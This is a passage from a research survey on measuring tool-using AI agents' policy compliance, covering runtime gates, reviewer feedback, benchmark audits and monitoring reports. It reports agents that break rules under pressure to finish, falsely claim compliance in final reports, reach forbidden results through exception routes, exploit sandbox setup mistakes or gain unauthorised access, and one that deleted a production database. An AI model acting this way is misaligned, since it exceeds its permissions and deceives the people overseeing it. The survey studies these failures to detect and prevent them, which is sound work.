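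Soteria's gate, which uses the order of calls and their results, removed every remaining violation of its specifications without lowering task completion. Palumbo and colleagues' rules run on a record that also includes messages. Kang and colleagues object that the published airline rules recognise a confirmation by matching keywords, so they may miss one that is worded differently. The objection comes from a competing team, but it points to the same division of work as before, in which code checks calls, their order and records, and a judge decides what the customer meant.

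### Guiding the whole procedure

PolicyGuard helped much less outside the airline tasks. With GPT 5.4, it gained one task out of 114 in each of retail and telecoms. The telecoms policy is mostly ordered steps, such as diagnosing a fault before telling the customer what to change, and an agent can get these wrong without making any call that a gate would check.

Kang and colleagues stated that avoiding this requires the verifier to run before the agent acts at every point where the agent could first depart from the required procedure. Without that coverage, even a perfect verifier cannot guarantee the procedure. A check that runs only before record changes covers only the departures that are themselves record changes.

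Their second system, PolicyGuide, is the workflow tracker that reports the first step the agent has not yet satisfied. A judge does the tracking before the agent answers each customer message. The workflow is a graph of lookups, questions, decisions and permitted changes. A model builds the graph from the policy in advance, and people check it against the policy text. Facts must come from tool results, while choices and consent can come from the customer's messages.

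The table gives the share of tasks on which GPT 5.4 succeeded in all four trials.

| Safeguard | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The retail differences are not statistically significant, but the telecoms gain is far too large to be noise. Over 200 runs of the airline tasks, PolicyGuide completed 15 more permitted changes than PolicyGuard but failed to refuse 2 forbidden ones, whereas PolicyGuard refused them all. An organisation might prefer PolicyGuard if one forbidden change does it more harm than missing about seven permitted ones.

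The full system's gain in telecoms depended on having both the graph and a separate judge. Across 40 telecoms tasks, the share that the agent completed in all four trials was 25.0% with no safeguard, 32.5% with the graph in the agent's own instructions, 35.0% with a separate judge that worked from the plain policy instead of the graph, and 67.5% with the full system. In retail, putting the graph in the agent's instructions lowered success from 57.5% to 35.0%.

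Two of the researchers also tested the order of steps by writing a checklist of required steps for the 40 telecoms tasks and applying it to four runs of each task. The checklist is the most direct measure of compliance in either trial.

| Safeguard | Successful runs with every required step | All runs that both succeeded and followed every step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 17.5% |
| PolicyGuard | 23.9% | 13.1% |
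| PolicyGuide | 63.4% | 56.2% |

The unguarded agent broke the procedure in nearly two-thirds of its apparent successes. PolicyGuide roughly tripled the share of runs that both completed the task and followed the procedure, but more than a third of its successes still missed a step.

PolicyGuide is more a guide than a veto, because it intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each customer message. It runs once per customer message, not before every action, so it doesn't meet the condition $C = D$ either. In a separate test, customers who tried to talk the agent into forbidden changes succeeded in 20.0% of trials with no safeguard, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. The judge costs about \$0.40 per conversation, far more than PolicyGuard. One team built and tested both systems, so an independent trial would make the results more convincing.

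### When feedback does harm

A reviewer that sends tool calls back for revision can lead an agent to replace a correct call with a wrong one. Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026), in *Reinforced Agent*, measured how often this happens. Their agent, built on GPT-4o, proposed a tool call, and a second model reviewed it before it ran. On single requests with a known right answer, the best reviewer, OpenAI's o3-mini, fixed 36.8% of the agent's errors but turned 11.7% of its correct responses into errors. The study scored these responses for correctness and did not test whether they complied with a policy.

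A ratio of three to one sounds comfortable, but the result depends on how often the agent is right to begin with. If the agent is right with probability $q$, the reviewer fixes a share $h$ of errors and breaks a share $d$ of correct responses, then reviewing helps only if

$$h(1-q) > dq, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q < \frac{h}{h+d} = \frac{0.368}{0.368+0.117} \approx 76\%.$$

Above that point, the reviewer does more harm than good. A reviewer that helps today's agent could therefore hurt a better one.

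But the published rates don't fit the published accuracy. The agent was already right about 91% of the time on the main tests, so the formula predicts a loss of about 7 points, yet accuracy rose slightly, to 91.8%. The paper defines the two rates in one place as shares of errors and of correct responses, and in another as shares of all cases, so the mismatch may come from how the researchers counted. The rates are better treated as a warning that harm is common than as precise estimates.

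One cause of harm was that the reviewer often rejected a call as incomplete for having no results, although the call hadn't run yet. Telling the reviewer that a call can stand alone reduced needless rounds of review from 23% of cases to 8%.

On τ²-Bench, feedback from the reviewer raised average success from 48.7% to 55.8%. All of the gain came from telecoms, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%, while airline and retail results fell slightly. Policy violations made up 31% of failures without the reviewer and 18% with it. If those shares cover all failed runs, violations fell from about 16% of runs to 8%. The share of failures in which the agent talked too much grew from 10% to 27%.

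Ta and colleagues also compared selection with repair directly, which few studies do, by letting the reviewer pick from five candidate responses instead of sending feedback. Feedback raised success more on average, again because of the telecoms tasks. On the airline tasks, however, feedback lowered success from 42.0% to 40.7%, while the four versions of selection raised it to between 42.7% and 48.0%. Selection may be better where feedback mostly disrupts an agent that was already doing well, though the difference is small given that there were 50 airline tasks.

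### Compliance and completion as separate counts

A gate can prevent violations, but it can't complete work that the agent leaves undone. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, the business benchmark by Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 165 of the 555 tasks include at least one prohibition, such as an action the agent must not take or a record it must not change. Across sixteen systems, 91.2% of runs on these tasks respected every prohibition, but only 66.8% passed every check, compared with 82.1% on tasks without prohibitions.

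Of the 876 failed runs on tasks with prohibitions, 644 broke no prohibition and usually failed because the agent got a required action wrong or left it out. If a perfect gate had caught the violations in the other 232 runs and the agent had then completed all of those tasks, success would have risen from 66.8% to at most 75.6%.

An agent's own account of its work can hide a failure. In one run, an agent charged a \$15.50 purchase twice. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed their checks. Only a check of the customer's loyalty points, which had doubled from 155 to 310, revealed the mistake.

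Most of those tasks allow an agent to finish within the rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) has 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent can't finish without breaking a rule. For example, a payment needs two signatures but has only one, and the second signer is away until the task ends. The agent can comply only by stopping short and reporting. The researchers put each rule either in an internal document or in the user's instructions, and ran each task with and without pressure to finish. The pressure was instructions to keep going until the work was done, plus up to six automatic reminders when the agent stopped early.

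| Where the rule appears | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The figures are averages over 12 open models. When agents were under pressure and the rule was in a document, violation rates ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across the models. Lee and colleagues tested no closed models and used one agent framework, so the averages are weak evidence about any particular product.

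In 98.3% of document-rule violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool, so ignorance of the rule wasn't the problem. A judge examined 178 violations by agents that had followed the same rule without pressure. In 60 of them, the agent falsely claimed in its final report that it had complied. In 52, the agent had used an exception route after the normal one was blocked, so a gate has to cover every tool that can produce the forbidden result.

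In these scenarios, a selector that rewards completion would pick a candidate that violated policy whenever the pool contained one. Repair carries a similar risk, because a loop that keeps sending an agent back until the task is done puts much the same pressure on it as the reminders did. The loop therefore needs to accept "I can't finish this" as an answer.

### When the policy changes

Guard code, checklists and workflow graphs are all copies of a policy, so they go out of date when the policy changes. PolicyGuard's judge would at least receive the new policy text, but it might also receive an old checklist that contradicts that text.

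Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT SKILLS UNDER CHANGE*, studied a similar problem with skills, which are stored procedures and rules that an agent reuses across tasks. Their benchmark pairs each change in facts, tools or policies with tasks that the change affects and tasks that should work as before. An update succeeds only if

$$R \times K \times B \times X = 1,$$

where $R$ is 1 if the affected tasks work again, $K$ if the unaffected ones still work, $B$ if the agent obeys the applicable rules and $X$ if it delivers the required output. If a new policy makes the goal impossible, a correct refusal counts as compliance but not as a successful update. The second condition matters most for over-blocking. If an airline shortens its cancellation window from 24 hours to 12, the updated gate must reject a request made at 20 hours and still accept one made at 6.

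The main experiments tested only whether the stored skill contained exactly the right content after each of a series of updates. Over four series of 16 steps, a method that made small, labelled edits and checked them had the content right at all 64 steps, while rewriting the whole skill each time had it right at 56. The eight failures came from a single mistake, which remained from step 8 to step 15 and was included in a backup, so restoring the backup brought it back.

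Yuan and colleagues also tested a lightweight check that ran before the full tests and rejected updates whose parts contradicted each other. On 17 candidate updates, it cut test runs from 32 to 8 without changing any decision. An organisation could screen new guard code the same way, then rerun both permitted and forbidden cases on the code that passes.

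## What audits of recorded runs and benchmarks reveal

An audit re-examines existing material, such as stored trajectories, labels or a benchmark's answer key. It needs no new agent runs and can apply rules that the original scoring left out, but it can only use what was recorded.

### From the chosen plan to the run

Choosing a compliant plan helps only if the agent carries it out. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models that each wrote a plan and then acted one step at a time, with the plan in view but nothing forcing them to follow it. A program matched the plan's steps to the recorded actions. It counted a plan as kept only if every step it could match appeared in the declared order, though other actions could come in between. The table shows the share of runs that kept their plan.

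| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Agents kept to long plans much less often than short ones. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps. Part of this drop is expected because a single missed step fails the whole run, and longer plans have more steps to miss. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time would keep to about a third of its five-step plans and a tenth of its ten-step plans.

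Oota and colleagues also built programs that force the agent to follow the structure of its plan. Task success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. The best method on ALFWorld tried several plans and kept the most promising run, so some of the gain there probably came from that selection.

These figures measure whether agents kept to their plans, not whether they complied with a policy. An agent can depart from a plan without breaking any rule. It can also follow every step of Plan B, which the program would count as keeping the plan, and still break the policy, perhaps by offering the customer compensation along the way. The facts can also change during a run, for example if the 24-hour limit passes while the agent waits for the customer to reply.

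Approving each step or plan separately can also miss violations. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. For instance, if a policy caps compensation at \$100 per customer, two payments of \$60 could each pass a check that looks at one payment at a time. So although an approved plan is a good reason to expect a compliant run, the run still has to be checked.

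### How often successful runs comply

A team could measure only success if successful runs nearly always complied with policy. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) compares success with compliance by replaying recorded runs through coded checks. The runs come from the airline tasks in τ²-Bench and from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the material an agent reads contains planted instructions.

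| Runs | Successful runs | Of these, runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, with a gate | 152 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Airline, without a gate | 189 | 10 (5.3%) |
| Airline, Gemma 4 without a gate | 98 | 17 (17.3%) |
| AgentDojo, without a gate | 570 | 71 (12.5%) |

About 99% of the successful runs in the first row and about 95% in the second had no violation. According to Yu, this is because a forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so the run fails anyway. Another reason for the low violation rate in the first row is that a gate had already blocked many violations.

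The third row, which Yu quotes from a companion paper, shows that success isn't a reliable stand-in for compliance even within one domain. The difference between 5.3% and 17.3% is too large to be due to chance. A team would have to measure the rate for its own agent, which would require building the compliance check first.

The AgentDojo figure partly results from a fault in the checks. In 26 of the 71 runs, the gate objected to the change the user had asked for. Without those runs, the rate is 7.9%. Yu recommends replaying ordinary runs before relying on a gate, to confirm that it doesn't refuse any requested change.

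An agent can also pass some airline tasks without changing any records, because those tasks call for a refusal. In one experiment, Yu trained a model to prefer runs without violations, and it made no changes to records in 60 airline runs. It still succeeded in 31.7% of them, compared with 21.7% for the original model. A report of success and violations should therefore include the number of changes the agent made.

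### Lookups leave no trace in the database

A test of the final state passes Plan A along with Plan B, because looking something up doesn't change the database.

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, measured how often agents have near-misses, which are runs that reach the right result although the agent skipped a check it needed. In one example, a customer says they booked that morning and gives the booking number, and the agent cancels the booking without looking up the date. In another, a customer tells a clinic's assistant that they are a Gold member, and nearly every agent applies the discount without checking. Both outcomes are right if the customer is telling the truth.

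The audit uses the guard code that ToolGuard generates from a policy:

1. Find each call in the recorded run that changed a record.
2. Run the guard code for that call and note which lookups the code makes.
3. Search the earlier part of the run for the same lookup, or for another that gives the same information.

If $R$ is the set of lookups that would supply a required fact, a change $m$ is a near-miss when none of them came before it:

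$$\text{NM}(m) = 1 \iff \text{there is no } r \in R \text{ with } r \prec m$$

Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models four times each on 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of τ²-Bench. Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of the runs that changed a record contained a near-miss, even when the final state was right. One of the researchers also read about 400 runs by two of the models and found near-misses in 7% of each model's runs. This rate is probably lower because it includes runs that changed nothing.

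The search in step 3 can go wrong. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the human labels exactly, but code written by GPT-5.1-Codex often missed lookups that were there, which produced many false alarms.

The audit covers only part of the policy. It counts a lookup even if the agent ignored the result, and it leaves out rules about confirmation, so it would miss Plan D's fault.

Near-miss rates also depend on how researchers count. In their first study, Kang and colleagues found fewer skipped lookups with PolicyGuard than without it for every agent. In their second study, they counted only changes in successful runs and found the opposite on airline tasks, where 32.5% of changes lacked a required lookup with PolicyGuard, compared with 25.4% with no safeguard. PolicyGuide had the lowest rate, at 15.6%. The telecom rates were all zero, but the researchers warn that this test was too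 easy to show that the methods were equally good.

Some faults depend on how one reads the policy. *Soteria* reports that a GPT-5.4-mini agent broke the researchers' specifications 29 times over 50 tasks. In one airline run shown in the paper, the agent cancelled two bookings without checking whether any legs had already been flown, and it got full credit. It had also upgraded one booking to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, which the researchers call a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But full credit requires the final database to match the expected one, so the benchmark's answer key apparently includes the upgrade, and either the key is wrong or the researchers read the policy too strictly.

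An audit can also penalize an agent for skipping a step that the policy doesn't require. *Willful Disobedience* describes an airline run that received full marks, although the agent didn't look up the booking again after cancelling it. The AgentPex tool counted this against the run because its predicted plan included that step. Checking the booking again is good practice, but skipping the check is a violation only if the policy requires it.

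### Answer keys that contradict the policy

People introduced the faults in τ-bench's original answer keys, but benchmarks that language models generate have similar problems. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) had five models of very different strength write airline and retail tasks from a policy. Judges then scored how well each task's expected behaviour fitted that policy.

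In the low-scoring airline tasks, the expected behaviour conflicted with the policy in five recurring ways. It included invented steps, failed to collect required information, skipped the customer's confirmation, handled compensation wrongly, or included forbidden actions. One answer key required the agent to offer travel insurance after booking, which the policy forbids, and to change a passenger's details without asking for confirmation, so an agent that followed the policy would lose marks. Because the researchers looked for these conflicts among low-scoring tasks, the list doesn't show how common they are.

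Koren and colleagues also scored the 50 human-written airline tasks in τ³-Bench. On a scale from 1 to 10, the fit between expected behaviour and policy averaged 5.3 according to one judge and 3.8 according to another. The answer keys mostly give only the outcome, such as whether to approve a cancellation, and the judges took off points for every required step that a key didn't mention, so these scores don't mean that half the keys are wrong. The judges' scores agreed only moderately with one person's ratings of 50 generated tasks, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.67 across the study's measures.

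The study's measure of coverage is more useful for judging what a benchmark score means. If the policy has $N$ rules and $T_k$ is the set of tasks in which the customer wants something that rule $k$ forbids, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of rules with } |T_k| \ge 3}{N}$$

For τ³-Bench's airline tasks, coverage was 31% according to one judge and 46% according to the other. At most two tasks test each of the remaining rules in this way, so an agent could ignore one of those rules with little effect on its score. The measure may understate coverage, because the researchers told the judges to leave out most rules about the agent's own procedure.

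### Errors in labels and the wording of rules

Labels that a script computes can be wrong too. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, wrote new rules for 300 recorded τ-bench runs, such as a ban on cancelling reservations, and had a script label which runs broke them. When they audited the labels, they found several that didn't match the rules:

- One rule banned changes to a reservation that the customer hadn't named. The script accepted only the six-character booking code, although customers usually describe the trip.
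- Another banned flights using an airport that the customer hadn't named. The script counted JFK as unnamed when the customer had said "New York".
- For a rule about changing two or more orders, the script counted order numbers that merely appeared when the agent looked up a profile.
- For a rule about charges or refunds above \$100, the script added up catalogue prices instead of actual payments.

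The researchers dropped the first two rules as ambiguous and corrected the labels for the others. An independent rewrite of the labelling code then exposed another mistake. The original script matched tool calls to results by an ID that most of the runs reuse, so it paired some completed actions with unrelated results. After the correction, the number of runs that broke the spending rule rose from 64 to 79. The earlier labels had therefore missed at least 15 violations, and a judge that found them would have seemed to raise false alarms.

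The same work shows that a judge's accuracy can depend on how a rule is worded. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model, read each run and gave it a suspicion score. Accuracy here is the chance that a violating run gets a higher score than a compliant one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the rules named the forbidden tool, accuracy was 0.83 on τ-bench and 0.97 on τ²-Bench's telecoms runs. When they described the same action in ordinary words, it was 0.77 and 0.82. For the rule "The agent should not reactivate a suspended phone line", it was 0.56.

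The score of a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, fell from 0.93 to 0.83 on τ-bench but only from 0.99 to 0.97 on the telecoms runs. Company policies are more likely to use a phrase like "cancel a booking" than a tool's name, so a test that uses tool names may overstate how well a judge will do in practice. A team could add the tool names to its rubric.

The wording mattered less when the 12B model summarised each run first. The model wrote a detailed account of the run's actions without seeing any rules, then used that account to judge whether the run had followed them. Rewording then lowered accuracy by less than 0.02. However, the accounts often left out who had done what. In 14 compliant telecoms runs, the account mentioned that roaming had been switched on but not that the customer had done it, and the model wrongly flagged 12 of these runs.

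### What the records leave out

A coded check can find a violation only if the record contains the facts the rule depends on. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) measured how much this limits an audit. In their scheme, a company that runs an agent writes promises about its behaviour as code and deposits money to back them. If a user reports a broken promise, an independent verifier runs the code on the recorded run, and the user is entitled to a payment if the code finds a violation. The scheme covers only objective rules, which a program can check against the record.

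The researchers tested it on three benchmarks, first with the records the agents' software normally keeps and then with added records. For τ³-Bench, they added a tool that asks the customer to approve an exact action and stores the answer.

| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected, normal records | Detected, added records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 93.4% | Not retested |
| τ³-Bench | 274 | 17.9% | 59.9% |
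| ClawsBench (office tasks) | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The overall rates depend heavily on AgentDojo, where a "violation" means a planted instruction succeeded. On the other two benchmarks combined, which test compliance with written policies, the checks detected 18% of violating runs with normal records and 59% with added records. A run counts as detected if the checks find at least one violation, so they may miss others in the same run.

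The customer's approval was the most important missing record. Once the missing records were added, checks that used the customer's approval detected violations in 136 of the τ³-Bench runs. Most of the undetected violations involved what the agent told the customer. In 81 runs, the checks couldn't determine whether the agent's statements came from the customer and the tools or the agent had made them up, so a judge would have to read the messages to decide.

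The checks raised false alarms in 6.7% of compliant runs with normal records. In most of these, the user had given permission in ordinary language that the code couldn't interpret. Other false alarms came from applying a rule too literally. To prevent loops, one ClawsBench rule requires an agent to change its approach after more than three identical calls. The check for this rule also flagged an agent that had sensibly reread a list while updating it.

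For the policy benchmarks, three language models voted on which runs contained violations. People agreed with the vote on 27 of 30 sampled τ³-Bench runs and 24 of 30 ClawsBench runs. The ClawsBench figure overstates how well the models detected violations, because people found five in the sample and the models found only one of them. At that rate, all 60 runs would contain about ten violations, close to the models' count of eight, but people and models largely disagreed about which runs contained them.

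*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same gap in the original τ-bench. None of its 26 tools records approval, although its policies require the agent to get confirmation before changing a record. In a search of 1,980 recorded runs, 88.7% contained a change, but only 52.5% contained explicit permission from the customer beforehand. In the other runs with a change, either the agent acted without permission or the customer gave it in words the search missed. The recorded runs also lack event times, so a program can't use them to check rules about timing.

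### Reports from deployment

Organisations' own reports don't always measure compliance. *Compositional Policy Violations* recounts that the insurer AIG reported that an early system built with Anthropic and Palantir reviewed business more than five times as fast and raised data accuracy from 75% to over 90%. A system could achieve both while skipping a required approval.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a gate already in use. When a classifier detects a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In runs inside its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources it wasn't supposed to access, though models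 did make use of mistakes in how people had set up the sandboxes.

An audit that finds no violations is more reassuring when it covers more runs. If a perfect monitor finds no violations in $n$ independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true violation rate is about $3/n$, which is 1% for 300 runs and 0.001% for 300,000. Real monitors miss some violations, which raises the limit.

An incident rate is useful only if it covers the runs in which the incident could have happened. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to real systems because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's review covered more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests. Dividing the incidents by that total would give a very low rate, but the rate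 could be much higher among tests with an internet connection, the only ones in which a model could reach outside systems.

Violation rates also depend on the unit being counted. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single model output, and a long run can contain hundreds. If a run has 200 completions and each has a 0.01% chance of a violation, about 2% of runs would contain one.

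Hua and colleagues examined nine publicly reported incidents, including one in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database during a freeze on changes. They judged that coded promises could have covered at least part of eight of the incidents, given the right records. Lists like this show what kinds of rules are worth checking, but not how often agents break them, because they include only failures that someone noticed and made public and do not count the total number of runs.

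Even a full count of runs and alarms needs a correction for the checker's mistakes. If $q$ is the share of runs that a checker flags, $d$ the share of violating runs it detects, and $a$ the share of compliant runs it flags by mistake, the true share of violating runs is

$$v = \frac{q - a}{d - a}.$$

Suppose a company reports that its checker flagged 10% of runs. Hua and colleagues' checks flagged about 2% of compliant τ³-Bench runs, though that figure rests on one false alarm in 53 runs. If the company's checker had the same false-alarm rate, the true violation rate would be about 14% at the detection rate they measured with added records, and about 50% at the rate they measured with normal records.
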